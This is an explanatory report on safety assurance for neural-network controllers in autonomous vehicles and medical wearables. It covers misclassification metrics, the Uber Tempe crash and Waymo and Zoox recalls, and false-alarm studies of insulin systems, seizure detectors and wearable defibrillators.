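# Safety assurance of neural-network controllers in autonomous vehicles and medical wearables: analysing critical misclassifications

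## Learned controllers, misclassification and the limits of accuracy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the answers, so nobody writes the network's behaviour down as rules. Such networks now interpret sensor data in driverless cars and wearable medical devices, and in some designs they also choose what the car or device does next. A neural-network controller is a system in which a trained network does either or both of these jobs.

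Safety assurance means finding out, and showing others, whether a controller is safe enough to use. For neural networks, much of this work concerns misclassification, since a network that classifies sensor data will sometimes choose the wrong class. Most of these errors are harmless, but a few can be fatal. The usual measure of a network's quality is accuracy, the percentage of inputs it classifies correctly, which does not distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones.

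### From sensor to action and back

As a driverless taxi approaches a pedestrian crossing, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) deliver new measurements several times a second. The perception component turns these into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead at the kerb. Inside this component, a classifying network computes one number for each of its classes and returns the class with the largest number, a rule that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) states formally. The network therefore returns a label for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training examples.

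The decision component turns the description into an action, here braking. The next measurements then come from a taxi that is moving more slowly and is nearer the kerb. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's action changes what its sensors measure next.

An insulin pump with a glucose sensor has the same parts. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, an algorithm works out a dose, the pump delivers it and the body responds. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does most of its damage over years, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. This loop is slow. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a small trial in which a meal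 produced a detectable rise in glucose only after about 20 minutes. The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, whereas a taxi that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there can release the brake a moment later.

The network can perform different steps in the chain. In that trial, the meal-detecting network handled only perception. It read 32 quantities computed from the previous two hours of glucose and insulin data, then estimated the probability that the wearer had eaten and the size of the meal. When the probability exceeded 0.86, the system proposed a dose for the wearer to confirm. Otherwise, the pump ran on model predictive control, a conventional algorithm that forecasts glucose under different doses and picks the best schedule. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes AIDANET,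 an experimental system in which a very small network calculates the dose instead. Six adults tried it in a pilot. A closed loop can also work without a neural controller. The system in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* uses conventional predictive control to dose without any meal announcements.

In autonomous vehicles, one network can replace the whole chain from sensor data to steering command. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discussed an early example and advised against such end-to-end designs because they lack the stable, separate components that safety engineers are used to inspecting. Researchers kept building them, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) treats them as the emerging pattern. When perception is a separate component, someone can compare its label with the actual object, but an end-to-end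 network may output only a steering angle, in which case a misclassification shows up only as bad driving, if at all.

### Errors, hazards and two ways to fail

A misclassification is an output class that differs from the true class. Misclassifications include false negatives, where the detector misses an object or event that is present, and false positives, where it reports one that is not. A misclassification is critical if it can lead to harm in the situation where it occurs.

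A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and it comes between the error and the injury. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of a car that follows another too closely. If the taxi labels the pedestrian a lamp post, the hazard is a car that keeps its speed towards an occupied crossing. A better camera frame, a second sensor or the pedestrian's own reflexes may still prevent a collision. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

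Hazards can arise when a part fails, as when a camera cable works loose or a glucose sensor loses its connection. They can also arise when every part works as built but the system is still not good enough, as when the network mistakes a person in a costume for a poster even though the camera and computer are working. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers the second kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) explains that in SOTIF a functional insufficiency, such as poor performance in fog, leads to a wrong output only when a triggering event occurs, in this case fog.

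Most misclassifications fall under SOTIF, which weakens the familiar defence of redundancy. A duplicate can take over when a part breaks, but two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki therefore suggest pairing pedestrian recognisers that have different models and different training data. However, they count a flawed training set as a fault, and on that reading some misclassifications fall under ISO 26262 instead.

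### Counting errors

Testers measure a classifier by running it on examples whose true class they know and recording the results in a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. Suppose a wearable heart monitor checks 100,000 stretches of data for a dangerous rhythm that is present in 0.5% of them (its prevalence). The monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it detects the rhythm in 95% of the stretches that contain it, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it raises no alarm in 98% of the stretches that don't. These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

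| | Rhythm present | Rhythm absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
| No alarm | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 475 out of 2,465, or about 19%, so four alarms in five are false. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

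The result surprises people because a 2% error rate is small, but it applies to the stretches without the rhythm, which are 199 times as common as those with it. On a test set in which half the stretches contained the rhythm, the same monitor would have had a positive predictive value of 98%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, seems an even less sensible measure here. The monitor's accuracy is 98.0%, but a monitor that never sounds an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.5%.

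Driving researchers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", as the formulas in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) show. They seldom quote specificity for object detection, because the pedestrians absent from a street scene cannot be counted. In a medical example, the meal detector of Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues found 20 of 24 meals, a sensitivity of 83.3%. Four of its detections were false, which gives a positive predictive value of about 83%. With only 24 meals, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 63% to 95%.

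### Why a good score does not establish safety

All these figures give every error the same weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that standard detection scores penalise a detector as much for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They estimated how hard a vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error, using three detectors and two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern. The estimate is meant to identify errors worth a closer look, and they say it does not prove the rest harmless. Still, it suggests that the raw count can make a system look worse than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that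 fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss lowers the score but in all likelihood changes nothing on the road.

Average accuracy can also make a system look safer than it is, because errors cluster. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, trained an image classifier to 99.04% accuracy on a standard test set of animals and vehicles, and the remaining errors were concentrated in pairs such as cat and dog or truck and automobile. Confusing a cat with a dog harms no one, but a driving network with the same accuracy could make most of its errors by confusing pedestrians with empty road. Designers can penalise the more dangerous errors more heavily during training, as Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues did for overestimating a meal, the error that leads to too much insulin. A network trained this way might well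 be slightly less accurate but safer.

The same misclassification can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at the next, so even a full list of the classes a network confuses would not establish whether the system is safe. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, show this with a toy model of a car that must stop beside a pedestrian on the pavement. When a pedestrian is present, the perception component at each step reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, some other object with probability 2/15 and nothing with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step.

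With the same classifier and confusion matrix, the car's chance of stopping for a pedestrian depends on its speed. At the lowest speed it can stop in a single step, so it needs only one correct report at the right moment, which has a probability of 10/15, or 67%. At speed 10 it must slow down from the start. The first nine reports must each be of a pedestrian or an object, since the car slows for either, and the tenth must be of a pedestrian. The probability of that is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%.

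The model overstates the benefit of low speed because it draws a new error at every step, which gives a slow car many chances to correct a mistake. Real errors can persist across steps. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. A control loop that relies on later detections to correct earlier ones gains little from a lower speed when the later detections are just as wrong.

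In the insulin trial, the relevant state was the wearer's glucose. An index of low-glucose risk stayed at zero after three of the four false meal detections. The fourth occurred after a participant ate rescue carbohydrate, a fast-acting sugar taken to counter low glucose. The network misclassified the resulting glucose rise as a meal, at a time when extra insulin is especially undesirable. The index reached 3.3, below the investigators' threshold of 5.0 for increased risk. For future versions, they propose turning off meal detection once the wearer reports eating rescue carbohydrate. This would change the system around the network without changing the network's accuracy.

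Testers can score a network only on the inputs they have. Conventional software has the same limit, but engineers work around it with written requirements. Salay and Czarnecki describe how this works in the car industry. Engineers first list the hazards and set a safety goal for each. They refine the goals into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements for particular pieces of software, checking each new document or piece of code against the level above. They also derive tests from the requirements. A reader can then trace each piece of code back to the hazard it guards against. For example, if a pump has the rule "if predicted glucose is below 70 mg/dL, suspend insulin", an engineer can check the code against that rule and test it at 69, 70 and 71. The rule also specifies what the pump should do in cases that nobody will test.

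No such sentence exists for "pedestrian". People recognise pedestrians in wheelchairs, in costumes and half hidden behind vans, but they cannot write down the rule they use, let alone express it in pixel values, which is why engineers turned to training. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an implicit specification, but it is a poor substitute for an explicit one because a finite set of examples does not settle the right answer for anything outside it, and the dangerous cases tend to be the rare ones that it under-represents. A deep perception network usually lacks both a specification and an implementation that humans can interpret. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect of each defect on the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. They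 found that about half would still apply to software without a specification. For software with a specification but an implementation that no human can interpret, nearly all the testing methods would still apply, but only a quarter of the verification methods would.

Some requirements for learned components, however, are easy to write. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki note that "identify pedestrians" is a requirement that engineers can trace to a hazard, and that partial rules can help, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Badithela and colleagues observe that requirements on the whole vehicle, such as keeping five metres from obstacles, are simpler to state than requirements on perception. Engineers still lack a statement of which sensor readings count as a pedestrian, complete enough to check the network against.

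The gap is not inherent to neural networks. AIDANET's network imitates an existing dosing algorithm, so its developers could compare the two dose by dose. In a retrospective analysis, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and there were no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The comparison covers only the glucose histories in the data, and it would not reveal flaws the network copied from the original algorithm. But it does check the network against a stated function, which the developers of a pedestrian detector do not have.

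## How perception and decision errors have led to failures on the road

In most driverless cars, the software that receives a label such as "pedestrian" first predicts where the labelled object will go, then plans a path that avoids it. This prediction step comes between perception and decision, and it can go wrong even when both of them work. Some companies also have a person in the car or at a remote desk to step in when the software is wrong or unsure. Crashes and recalls since 2018 include failures of perception, prediction, decision and human supervision, as well as several cases in which no public document identifies which of these failed.

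### Tempe, March 2018

The most fully documented case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system in a Volvo SUV, with a human operator behind the wheel. Shortly before 10 pm, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, away from any crosswalk, when the SUV hit her at 39 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's logs to reconstruct what the software had computed in the last few seconds. The system had reported no sensor or system failure, so the hazard was of the kind that ISO 21448 covers.

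Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the locations where the sensors had already detected it, and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could extrapolate their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

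The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as a new object, and without her past positions it could not work out that she was moving sideways. The timeline below comes from the logs, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also reproduces.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
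|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
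| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering no longer possible; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds a warning; plans a gradual slowdown |

For the first four seconds, the software predicted that she would either stay still outside the SUV's lane or travel parallel to it. Neither prediction crossed the SUV's path, so the software had no reason to brake. The SUV slowed slightly after 2.5 seconds, but only for a planned right turn.

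"Bicycle" was an understandable label for a woman pushing a bicycle, but much of the failure came from the software switching between labels. If it had kept this one, it could have built up a tracking history, although its assumption that bicycles follow their lane might still have led it to mispredict her path. A confusion matrix counts each wrong label separately and doesn't show how often the label changes.

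The decision component then added a delay. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s², about 70% of what the SUV's brakes could deliver, or a deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it warned the operator and slowed the car gently, without trying to reduce the severity of the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

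The four seconds before the one-second delay probably mattered more than the delay itself. Based on the logged speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the emergency began. Even if it had started braking at once, with deceleration building up at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the SUV short of her, but the software recognised the emergency almost a second after that limit.

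Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one set of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

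After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and to brake in an emergency even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one scene that the developers already knew, and the new version also included other changes.

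Perception, prediction, the braking rule and the human operator all failed in the Tempe crash. The public documents do not make clear why the software never chose the label "pedestrian". At one point the NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk and a design that ignored jaywalkers. Elsewhere it treats the labelling and the system's inability to predict jaywalking as separate shortcomings, and says identifying objects is challenging for any such system. The NTSB was firmer that Uber should have expected the situation and added further layers of protection, because its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

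### San Francisco, October 2023

Systems can misclassify events as well as objects. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact to avoid blocking traffic, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph, with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise described this sequence in its November 2023 recall report, which covered 950 cars.

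The failure was in perception, since pulling over is a sensible response to the collision that the software had inferred. The rule was also partly at fault because it allowed a car that had hit something to move on the basis of one classification, without checking whether anybody was beneath it.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, disclosed a related weakness in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). If somebody was lying right beside a stationary or barely moving Zoox car, the car could in rare cases set off without continuing to detect them. Zoox argued that the risk did not extend to higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff to investigate, but in San Francisco no human checked before the car moved.

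### School buses

Most of the evidence since then comes from recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect writes its own report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For a company that owns its whole fleet, the remedy is usually a software update. The report form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it empty in all four reports they filed on school buses, floods, construction zones and smoke. The public can therefore learn about causes only from the descriptions and chronologies elsewhere in the reports.

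Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, explained one such failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then set off again while the signals were still on. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do, and with the new predictions the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way. The car then drove on to clear the road.

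Perception worked in this case, since the cars had recognised the bus and yielded to it. The failure began with a prediction error, which affected the cars' driving because a decision rule prioritised getting out of the way over staying put. Waymo's fix reversed that priority. The feature had not caused this problem before the August release, so an earlier test that found it safe would have been correct at the time.

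Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Citations are a poor count of violations because somebody has to see each violation and issue a citation. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Tanya Topka (2025) referred to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* adds six from schools in Atlanta.

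Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the Austin district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, on 12 January 2026, in which the human fallback failed rather than the software. A Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

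On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. By mid-November 2026, NHTSA had reached no finding.

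Without the total, it is hard to judge the fix from "a majority". The first known event was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened almost a year after the fix. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and the cars met buses at a steady rate, about 86% of the incidents would fall after the fix if it had done nothing. If 55% did, which is also a majority, the weekly rate would have dropped by about four-fifths. The later incidents may also have causes that the fix never addressed, like the wrong answer from Michigan, and NHTSA has said that it wants to identify them.

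### Flooded roads

In May 2026 Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles and described one incident. On 20 April an unoccupied car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that was "potentially untraversable", slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, its cars may slow for such water without stopping.

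This is among the clearest decision errors in the filings. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, and it gives the sensors more time to examine an obstacle that may be harmless, but it doesn't help a car that is about to lose its grip on the road. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt, however. Waymo did not disclose the software's estimate of the water's depth or the confidence level of that estimate, so a perception component that underestimated the danger may have contributed.

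Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, without changing the driving software. To do this, it changed its maps and kept cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall listed the final remedy as still under development.

### Freeway construction zones

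Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human. The amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, lists 13 events in two places. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In these six, cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests a perception error. Missing map data may also have contributed, since the remedy includes better identification of planned zones.

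The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first is a decision error, which requires ranking hazards differently, and the second is a perception error. Waymo did not report which explanation applied to which car. Its update addressed both, and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which offers some protection against either error.

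Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days. Waymo did not say whether the cars on each day met the same closure, but clusters like these are to be expected when every car in a fleet runs the same software and so repeats the same mistake. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving after each cluster, and freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

### Smoke, and other recalls by Zoox

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox taxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The taxi braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless taxis and wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company found no similar events.

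That wording could describe either a car that fails to detect smoke or one that detects it and keeps driving. The late, hard braking suggests that the software detected something only at close range, which would make this mainly a perception failure. But Zoox did not disclose what triggered the brakes, and it said the update enhanced an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall, the top US road-safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews.

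An earlier Zoox recall, reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), covered 270 vehicles. A public summary, *Recall 25E029000* (2025), describes the defect as an inaccurate prediction when another vehicle slowly approaches from the side and stops. A crash could therefore happen even if the system correctly classified the other vehicle. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, for another earlier recall covering 332 vehicles, Zoox described the defect only as crossing lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. Errors in perception, prediction or planning could all cause this behaviour.

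### Sorting the failures

| Case | Had the software recognised the hazard? | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Detected an object, with wrong and changing labels | Perception, prediction, braking rule and human operator |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Detected a collision, of the wrong type | Perception, with a rule that relied on it too heavily |
| School buses, before the fix | Yes | Prediction, then decision |
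| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Unsure, so it stopped and asked | Remote human |
| Other school-bus incidents after the fix | Not public | Not settled |
| Flooded road | Yes, as a possible danger | Decision |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | No | Perception, perhaps with missing map data |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Not public | Perception, decision or both |
| Smoke | Not public | Perception or decision |

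Readers cannot estimate failure rates from this table because it contains only errors that led to a crash, a complaint or a recall. If a car misses a pedestrian but detects them a moment later, there is no public record of the error. Fleet crash rates are a separate measure, and calculating them also requires the miles driven. The companies wrote most of the accounts themselves. Tempe is the only case in which an outside body published the labels and predictions moment by moment, so readers can follow the error from sensor to brake only in that case.

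The table is evidence against judging a car by its perception component alone. Waymo's cars might have passed both a test of recognising a school bus with its lights flashing and a test of recognising water across a road.

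## How classification errors cause harm in worn medical devices

Unlike the cars in these crashes and recalls, which steered and braked by themselves, many worn medical devices cannot act on the body. A smartwatch that classifies its wearer's pulse as irregular can only display a message, and any harm depends on how the wearer responds. It therefore makes sense to grade worn devices by what follows from their output. A device that informs gives the wearer information to consider or take to a doctor. A device that warns calls for somebody to respond within seconds or minutes. A device that acts delivers a shock or a drug by itself.

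| Grade | Examples | Harm from a missed event | Harm from a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Irregular-pulse or blood-pressure notice on a watch | False reassurance, so the wearer puts off seeing a doctor | Worry, needless tests, perhaps needless treatment |
| Warns | Seizure alarm | Nobody comes to help | Lost sleep, and carers who respond more slowly |
| Acts | Wearable defibrillator, insulin controller | No shock, or too little insulin | A needless shock, or too much insulin |

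The grade depends on how the output is used, so the same sensor can appear in more than one row. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes an experimental system that estimates exertion from a smartwatch's heart-rate and movement data and adjusts insulin to match. Overestimating exertion could change the insulin dose in that system, while the same error in a fitness tracker would only make the log inaccurate.

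### Devices that inform or warn

A smartwatch usually measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. Its software may notify the wearer if it detects the irregular beats of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, or features of the pulse that tend to accompany high blood pressure. Either notification can come from a conventional rule, such as one about the spacing between beats, or from a trained neural network. The wearer can't tell from the message which method was used and has to check the product's documentation to find out.

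False reassurance is easy to underestimate because it happens when the watch displays nothing. Suppose 1,000 people, 300 of whom have undiagnosed high blood pressure, use a hypothetical feature that detects the condition with 40% sensitivity and 92% specificity. It notifies 120 of the 300 and 56 of the other 700, so about 68% of the notices are correct. Of the 824 people who receive no notice, 180 have high blood pressure, so the absence of a notice lowers a wearer's chance of having the condition only from 30% to 22%. Skipping a blood-pressure check because the watch gave no notice would be a mistake, even if the feature worked exactly as designed.

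Needless care is the larger problem in groups where the condition is rare. If only 5% of the 1,000 had high blood pressure, the same feature would notify 20 people correctly and 76 wrongly. The harm from a wrong notification depends on how easily a doctor can rule out the condition. A few arm-cuff readings will usually show whether someone has high blood pressure. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a normal heart trace in the clinic could mean either that the watch was wrong or that the abnormal rhythm had stopped. The patient may then need days or weeks of monitoring. If a doctor prescribes blood thinners because of a false detection, the patient risks bleeding for no benefit.

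Some informing devices recommend a specific action, and the wearer decides whether to take it. The insulin review describes ABC4D, which adjusts its suggested mealtime doses by comparing each meal with similar earlier ones. This method, case-based reasoning, is a form of AI but not a neural network. In a crossover trial that analysed data from 33 people, participants accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal recommendations, against 93.5% of those from an ordinary dose calculator, and their glucose control was no better with ABC4D. A wearer who overrides a recommendation can catch a dangerous error or discard good advice, and acceptance rates don't show which happened more often.

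A seizure detector must raise an alert sooner to be useful. It is typically a wristband or armband that measures movement, and sometimes heart rate or sweating, and alerts a carer when the pattern resembles a convulsive seizure. Some detectors use conventional thresholds and others use machine learning. False alarms per night are often a more useful measure than specificity, because hours without a seizure do not divide naturally into separate cases.

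Suppose a detector catches 90% of convulsive seizures and gives one false alarm every ten nights. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 23% for a wearer who has one seizure a month and 90% for a wearer who has one every night. One family might therefore rely on a detector that another switches off. A missed seizure can leave the wearer without help while they are struggling to breathe, and repeated false alarms may make a carer slower to respond to the next alarm.

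### The wearable defibrillator

A wearable cardioverter-defibrillator is a vest that monitors the heart for two abnormal rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia, the heart's lower chambers beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood. If the vest detects either rhythm, it warns the wearer and then, unless the wearer intervenes, delivers an electric shock that can restore a normal rhythm. Doctors prescribe it for people who may be at high risk of sudden cardiac death for a limited time, for example after a heart attack or while they wait to see whether a newly weakened heart recovers.

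Most of the evidence concerns one product, the LifeVest made by ZOLL. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes the LifeVest's detector as a proprietary algorithm that analyses heart rate and the shape of the QRS complex, the main electrical spike of each heartbeat. Both are standard in conventional signal processing, and nothing in the description suggests a neural network. The clinical studies are therefore poor evidence about how well networks recognise arrhythmias, but they do show what happens when people live for months with a detector of rare, deadly events. A neural detector would face the same problem.

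The device takes five or six seconds to recognise a suspect rhythm and another ten to confirm it. It then vibrates, sounds a loud siren and plays a spoken warning to bystanders. It can deliver a shock no sooner than 30 seconds after recognition, and a conscious patient can prevent the shock by pressing a button. The patient therefore acts as a second classifier with much better information, because someone in ventricular fibrillation loses consciousness within seconds and cannot press the button.

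Kovacs and colleagues used a Swiss registry covering 12 hospitals. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) covers patients at a Berlin hospital, and *Experience with a Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillator in 436 Patients* (Nägele, Groene and colleagues, 2022) covers patients at a Hamburg hospital. In all three studies, doctors reviewed stored recordings to judge what the heart had been doing.

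| | Berlin | Hamburg | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 134 | 436 | 456 |
| Alarms | 3,019 false ones | 3,135 in all | 10,653 in all |
| Patients affected | 78 | 206 | 324 |
| Correct alarms | Counted separately | 38 | 111 of the 2,996 lasting at least 30 seconds |
| Needed shocks | In 3 patients | None | In 17 episodes |
| Needless shocks | None | None | None |

The Hamburg figures give a positive predictive value of 1.2%. Most patients never had ventricular tachycardia, the rhythm the device was meant to detect, so nearly all the alarms were false. Among the six patients who did have it, 41% of alarms were correct. Even if better software removed nine in ten of the false alarms and kept all 38 correct ones, only about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

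Even when the alarms in Hamburg were correct, the patients did not need a shock. The episodes lasted 12 seconds on average, at about 160 beats a minute, and the patients' circulation remained stable. Nägele and colleagues credit intensive drug treatment for the absence of worse rhythms and conclude that patients treated this way rarely need the device's shocks. They acknowledge that many of their patients probably had a low risk to begin with.

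None of these studies can measure sensitivity. The device stores only the episodes that trigger an alarm, so if it missed a dangerous rhythm, the only evidence would be a collapse or a death. Nobody in Hamburg died while under observation, which is reassuring but is weak evidence of sensitivity because nobody in that group needed a shock.

In Berlin, 2,917 of the 3,019 false alarms came from artefacts, meaning electrical noise from things such as movement or poor contact between electrode and skin. Dang and colleagues call only the other 102 "misclassified". In those, the device mistook a real but less dangerous heart rhythm for a deadly one, but labelling noise as a deadly rhythm is also a misclassification. A better algorithm is needed to tell real rhythms apart, while a better-fitting vest may reduce the noise. Patients whose main heartbeat spike was taller on the vest's recording had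 fewer artefact alarms, which Dang and colleagues take as a sign that good contact helps.

The alarms were also spread very unevenly among patients. One Berlin patient had 1,438 artefact episodes, nearly half of all the false alarms in the study. In Switzerland the mean was 24.4 alarms per patient per month but the median was 3, and 49 patients averaged at least one a day. An average false-alarm rate would therefore overstate the nuisance for most patients and badly understate it for the few who are most likely to give up on the device.

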